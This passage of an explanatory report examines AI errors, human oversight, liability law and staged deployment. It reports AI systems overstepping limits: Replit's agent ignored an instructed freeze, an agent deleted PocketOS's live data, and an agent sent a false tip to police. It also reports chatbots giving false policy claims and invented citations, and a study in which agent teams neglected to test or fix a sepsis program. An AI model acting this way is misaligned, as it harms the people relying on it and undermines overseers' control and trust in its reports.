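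The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 84.5% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% in one AI group and 70.6% in the other. The paper's abstract describes consultants using AI as 19% less likely to be correct, but the drop is 19 percentage points, as MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* makes clear.

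Most of these consultants could do the task without AI. If 84.5% would have succeeded alone and about 65% succeeded with AI, the model led nearly a quarter of the capable ones to a wrong answer. The experiment does not show how often this happens at work, because the researchers chose a task that was hard for the model. A current model might solve it easily.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond GPT-4 and consultants. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

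Checking the strongest models' work may become harder if they now fail mainly in taste and judgment, as Mollick thinks. A supervisor can spot a wrong sum by redoing it, but may have to think through the whole problem to notice a poor judgment.

### Invented sources in paid work

In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that staff had used a GPT model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

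Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them partly because the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. A reader who didn't know the colleague's work would have had to look up the references, which takes minutes but seems unnecessary in a report from a well-known firm.

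Lawyers make the same mistake in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It has grown very quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| December 2025 | about 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The first count comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the second from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the third from Vaquill, a legal technology company. Vaquill also reports that 1,492 of the cases are American. Between the last two counts, the database grew by about five cases a day. Some of the growth may reflect judges checking citations more carefully, and some of the cases involve people who represent themselves. The database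 also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

Penalties vary widely. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to attract wide attention. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He had found their brief persuasive until he looked up the decisions it cited and discovered that some did not exist. In a British immigration case that November, the tribunal referred a lawyer for professional discipline, according to Charlotin.

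Lawyers have the time, training and authority to check citations, so they miss false ones mostly because they don't check. Specialised software reduces the risk, but it may also reduce checking, because a lawyer who assumes the software cannot invent a case has little reason to read the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal tools that search real documents before answering still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time.

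### Laws that rely on a human supervisor

Many governments allow agencies to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. They also let an agency or vendor shift the blame for a bad system to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors.

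The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is useful, but the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to judge AI output and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit this evidence to public review. Even a poor checker catches some errors, and in the table above one who catches 40% of them still prevents eight. This supports Green's proposal as much as it weakens it, because an agency that had measured the 40% rate would know not to rely on the checker alone.

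Hawley also warns against treating a person's presence as proof of control. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He contrasts Patriot units with submarine crews and air traffic controllers, whose organisations train them to expect failures. Patriot training now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still happened in later tests when events didn't follow the script.

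### Better displays and planted errors

Better displays can help a supervisor who is already paying attention. The Defense Science Board recommended new displays and more operator control for Patriot. In Tempe, an alarm at the start of the one-second delay would have given the operator 1.2 seconds of warning instead of 0.2. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late. But she doubted that a display could keep operators attentive, since they will not watch a screen for a failure they do not expect.

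A company can plant errors to give its checkers something to find and to measure how many they miss. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a company plants 50 errors and its staff find 20, they are catching about 40%. If they also find eight real errors, there were probably about 20 real errors in total, and 12 got through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The company must also remove any planted errors that staff miss before they take effect.

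Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Planted errors need not reduce trust in the computer if staff know that they come from a separate test, but they do add to the work of checking.

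Another option is to have a person do the work and the AI check it. Penda Health's clinicians in Nairobi worked this way and made fewer errors. They had to think about each patient before the AI commented, so they kept practising the skill they needed to judge its advice. This saves less labour, so companies that want to cut staff seldom choose it.

### A second AI as checker

An AI checker doesn't get bored, and some checks suit software very well. A program can search a legal database for every case a filing cites, and Charlotin now offers an automated reference checker. Such a program would catch invented cases more easily than real ones that a lawyer has misdescribed. The British filing cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones, so checking only whether each case existed would have missed those four.

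A second model helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same errors, 10% do. The automated judge of freelance projects accepted more than twice as many projects as people did, which is another reason for caution.

Agents may also check less when they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that chose which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

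Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from that of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

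The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap between the two. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, which is often sensible, but none took responsibility for the whole program.

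Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The study covers only Claude models. Its goals also conflicted, so a low safety score partly reflects a choice to save money and does not measure how many ordinary mistakes a reviewer would miss. But the remedy resembles what was missing in Tempe and Kuwait, where the person meant to prevent the accident lacked either the attention or the information to do it. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people and computers would have the same trouble as human teams if nobody made clear who was responsible for what.

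## Who pays for errors, and how deployment can be limited

An organisation has less reason to check an AI system's work when somebody else bears the consequences of the errors it misses. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, a proposed US law, argue in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that unless companies are accountable for unsafe products, "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions".

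### The argument from shifted costs

The argument that organisations deploy AI too early has four premises:

1. The organisation that deploys a system keeps the savings.
2. Customers, patients or bystanders bear part of the loss when the system fails.
3. The organisation compares its own savings with its own losses.
4. Reputation and lawsuits return too little of the other people's loss to the organisation.

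If S is the saving per case, e the rate of errors, L the loss from an error and b the share of that loss the organisation bears, it will deploy the system when

S > b × e × L

but the system does more good than harm only when S > e × L. Suppose a system saves $5 a case, and one case in 100 contains an error that costs $1,000. The expected loss is $10 a case, twice the saving. An organisation that bears 20% of the loss pays $2 and gains $3, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it had to bear more than half.

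Competition can force a company to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. Some of the customers who risk an error therefore also gain from the system, but bystanders usually don't.

Who bears the loss varies even more. Zillow lost its own money on its houses, and a company that buys a useless AI tool wastes its own budget. Making others pay cannot explain these mistakes, which are probably due more to overconfidence. In Robodebt and MiDAS, by contrast, the agencies mistakenly billed people for debts they did not owe.

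People in organisations consider more than money. Doctors have duties to their patients, for example, and many managers would refuse to profit from injuring people. But a manager with a savings target may never see the losses outside the department.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Tesla owes about $243 million under the Benavides verdict, Cruise lost its permits and its chief executive, and the Australian government has agreed to pay Robodebt's victims hundreds of millions of dollars. But these cases involved deaths, a severe injury or an error that affected hundreds of thousands of people. Most AI errors do much less harm, and few people sue over a small loss. The Australian money also comes from taxpayers, so it may do little to deter the officials who make such decisions.

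### The Air Canada case

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew at full price and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

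British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, which matters for any company that hopes to leave the checking to its customers.

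Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had waited 15 months. If 100 passengers had each lost C$650.88 and only one had sued, the airline would have paid just over 1% of their total loss.

Bad publicity may have cost Air Canada more than the award did. But publicity hurts a company only if its customers hear of the error and can go elsewhere. A benefit claimant cannot choose another government, and a pedestrian is not a robotaxi company's customer. Group lawsuits can help, but the victims have to know that they share a problem. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes a code editor, told a user that a new rule limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that no such rule existed. A customer who believed the bot might have bought a second subscription and never learned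 of the error.

### Later rulings on chatbots

A German court has since reached a similar result. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) reports that a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot gave the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making these claims, in a judgment that was not yet final in early June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. But an order to stop costs a company little unless the company repeats the false claim.

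A Chinese court ruled for the developer of a chatbot that gave a user named Liang false information about university admissions. The chatbot had insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. City News Service reports that the court rejected the claim because AI cannot make a legally binding promise. The Canadian tribunal also declined to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but there this helped the customer. The facts of the cases differed too, since Air Canada was describing its own fares, which it could easily have checked, whereas a general chatbot answers questions about almost anything.

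In England, a group of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce began consulting in January 2026 on who should answer for harm from AI, according to New Law Journal. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes that the law treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company already answers for what its human employees write and sign, so it should not escape responsibility by using software. This is a sensible rule for protecting customers, but it leaves open whether the deployer can recover its losses from the company that made the model.

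### Developers, deployers and the draft SAFE AI Act

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the United States has few precedents for dividing the cost of AI errors between developers and deployers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favour existing liability law over new rules, but legal experts doubt that this law is strong enough.

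There is a good case for holding both the developer and the deployer responsible. The developer can fix a fault for every customer at once, while the deployer knows the operating conditions and decides what the agent can access. At PocketOS, for example, a key with fewer permissions would have prevented the deletion.

Contracts often put most of the cost of an error on the deployer. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a company that pays $20,000 a year and suffers a $1 million loss would recover at most 2% of it. Unlike a business, which can read the contract before signing, an injured outsider never agreed to any terms.

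The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The false tip to the Philadelphia police looks like such an action. A company that lost its own database to an agent would apparently have to rely on its contract. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the outline as a set of minimum standards that states could exceed. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

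Other proposals overlap with it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want both developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when agents hack into systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, has drafted a model law that would hold developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also void contracts that make someone else cover these developers' losses.

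### The European Union's rules

European victims will soon find it easier to claim against the makers of AI products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. One of its introductory clauses, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, says that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

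Few victims could find a defect inside a neural network, so the directive requires courts to presume one in some cases, such as when a company fails to hand over relevant evidence or a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

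Under the directive, another person's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim either. In the Benavides case, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the jury mostly blamed the driver. Victims in a similar case under the directive could claim full compensation from the carmaker if they established that the car was defective.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. It would not cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets, a company's deleted database or a wrongly stopped benefit. A maker can also escape liability if no one could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That exception could become important for AI, because models often fail in ways that surprise their developers.

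The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm by setting duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. For systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. European employers can therefore use hiring software without meeting the postponed duties until December 2027, though other laws still apply.

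### Insurance

Insurance could make a deployer pay for risk before anything goes wrong, because an insurer can charge more for a worse system. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

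Insurers are understandably cautious. They can afford to cover one company's chatbot errors, but a fault in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of companies in the same week. If a policy excludes AI errors, the deployer bears the loss, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the loss may bankrupt a small company and leave the victim unpaid.

Specialist firms have started to fill gaps in insurance for AI errors. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot gave wrong answers 5% of the time in that assessment and still does, the policy would not pay. It therefore does not protect a buyer who gave the system an unsuitable task from the beginning.

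### Permissions that match the damage

Whoever pays for errors, an organisation can limit the losses by using a system only for work it has been shown to do correctly. The safest way to start is to run the system on real cases alongside the staff, without acting on its output. Comparing both sets of results with the correct answers then shows the system's error rate and also the staff's, which few organisations know.

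A trial of an AI system usually shows that it handles some kinds of case much better than others. The organisation can then restrict the system to the cases it handles well, provided that someone can recognise them beforehand. A limit such as "simple refunds under $50" is usable because a program can check it, unlike "requests the agent will understand".

Agents also need limits on what they may do. The most useful distinction is whether anyone can undo the action.

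| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply that a person will send | Nothing has happened yet | The agent works alone |
| Change a delivery date | Yes, cheaply | The agent works alone, and staff check a sample |
| Pay a refund | Sometimes, with effort | The agent works alone up to a fixed sum |
| Delete live data or file a police report | Often not | A person approves each action, or the agent has no access |

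The access controls have to enforce these levels, because Replit's agent ignored a freeze that existed only in its instructions. Whether an action is reversible also depends on what else the agent can reach, such as the backups at PocketOS. Approvals should also be rare, because an employee who has to approve 200 actions a day will probably stop reading them.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

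n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost of checking at $15 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about $4,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about $45,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $450,000 |

A good system can easily fail this test. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate that the middle row allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A longer trial that allows a few failures is fairer. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials for the middle row to about 4,700.

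The trials must also resemble the real work, and checkers must notice the failures. If they miss half, the organisation needs twice as many trials. A new version of the model may have different faults, so the old results do not prove much about it. Ordinary trials cannot show how a system will respond to an attacker, however many are run.

For very rare disasters, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about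 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has driven roughly 270 million miles, but it has changed its software repeatedly over those miles. Researchers learn faster from minor crashes because they are much more common, but they then have to assume that cars that avoid minor crashes also avoid deadly ones.

### Expanding in stages and knowing when to stop

An organisation can use the same arithmetic to decide how fast to expand. After n cases without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so the organisation should expect at most about three failures in the next n cases. A company that jumps from 300 cases without a failure to 30,000 could have 300 failures before it learns how reliable the system is. Doubling the total at each stage is reasonable when a failure means a late parcel. When a failure could kill someone, three are too many, and the organisation needs limits that make the accident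 impossible or much less severe.

The company should also decide in advance what would end the trial. Suppose it tolerates errors in 1% of cases and agrees to stop if it finds a 16th error within the first 1,000. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of being stopped by bad luck, and one with a 2% rate would have about an 84% chance of being stopped. Without such a rule, managers can always find a reason to continue, as they did at MD Anderson. The rule is little use if the company has already dismissed the people who would take the work back.

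Most evidence that such limits work comes from laboratory tests. In some of these, agents broke fewer rules when a separate program checked their actions or when they could hand an impossible task to a person. Results in real use are mixed. Waymo's bad-weather restrictions did not prevent further trouble with flooded roads, but Amsterdam's pilot exposed a poor system before the city depended on it.

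This evidence comes from single cases and simulations. Comparing similar organisations that expanded at different speeds would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done that. The argument for expanding gradually therefore depends mostly on the arithmetic, which is sound as long as someone counts the failures.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm when a system already performs better than people. The IIHS figures for Waymo imply about 2.8 fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles than with human drivers. If a regulator held back 50 million miles of driverless travel and people drove them instead, there would be about 140 more such crashes.

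An organisation can make the same mistake by setting a required error rate without checking how often its employees make errors. Suppose employees make errors in 2% of 10,000 cases a month, and a system makes ten errors in a trial of 1,000 cases. With 95% confidence, the system's true error rate is below 1.7%, which is already lower than the employees' rate. If the system's true rate is 1%, then each month that employees keep handling the cases while the organisation tries to prove a rate of 1 in 1,000 leads to 100 extra errors. This assumes that the system's errors are as serious as the employees', which the organisation has to check.

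In 2017 Kalra and David Groves compared two policies for driverless cars in another RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, partly because the cars would improve with use. But by the reasoning in Kalra's earlier study, proving that the cars cause 10% fewer deaths would take many billions of miles of driving. A regulator would have to act on weaker evidence and be ready to reverse the decision.

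A company may even deploy too late if it pays for the harm its system causes but earns nothing from the harm it prevents. The maker of a driverless car, for example, may be sued by pedestrians the car hits but isn't paid by those it avoids, so it may keep a safer car off the road. This is a reason to reward proven safety, for instance with lower insurance premiums, but not to deny injured pedestrians compensation. A company whose fleet prevents 300 crashes and causes ten new ones can afford to compensate the victims of those ten properly.
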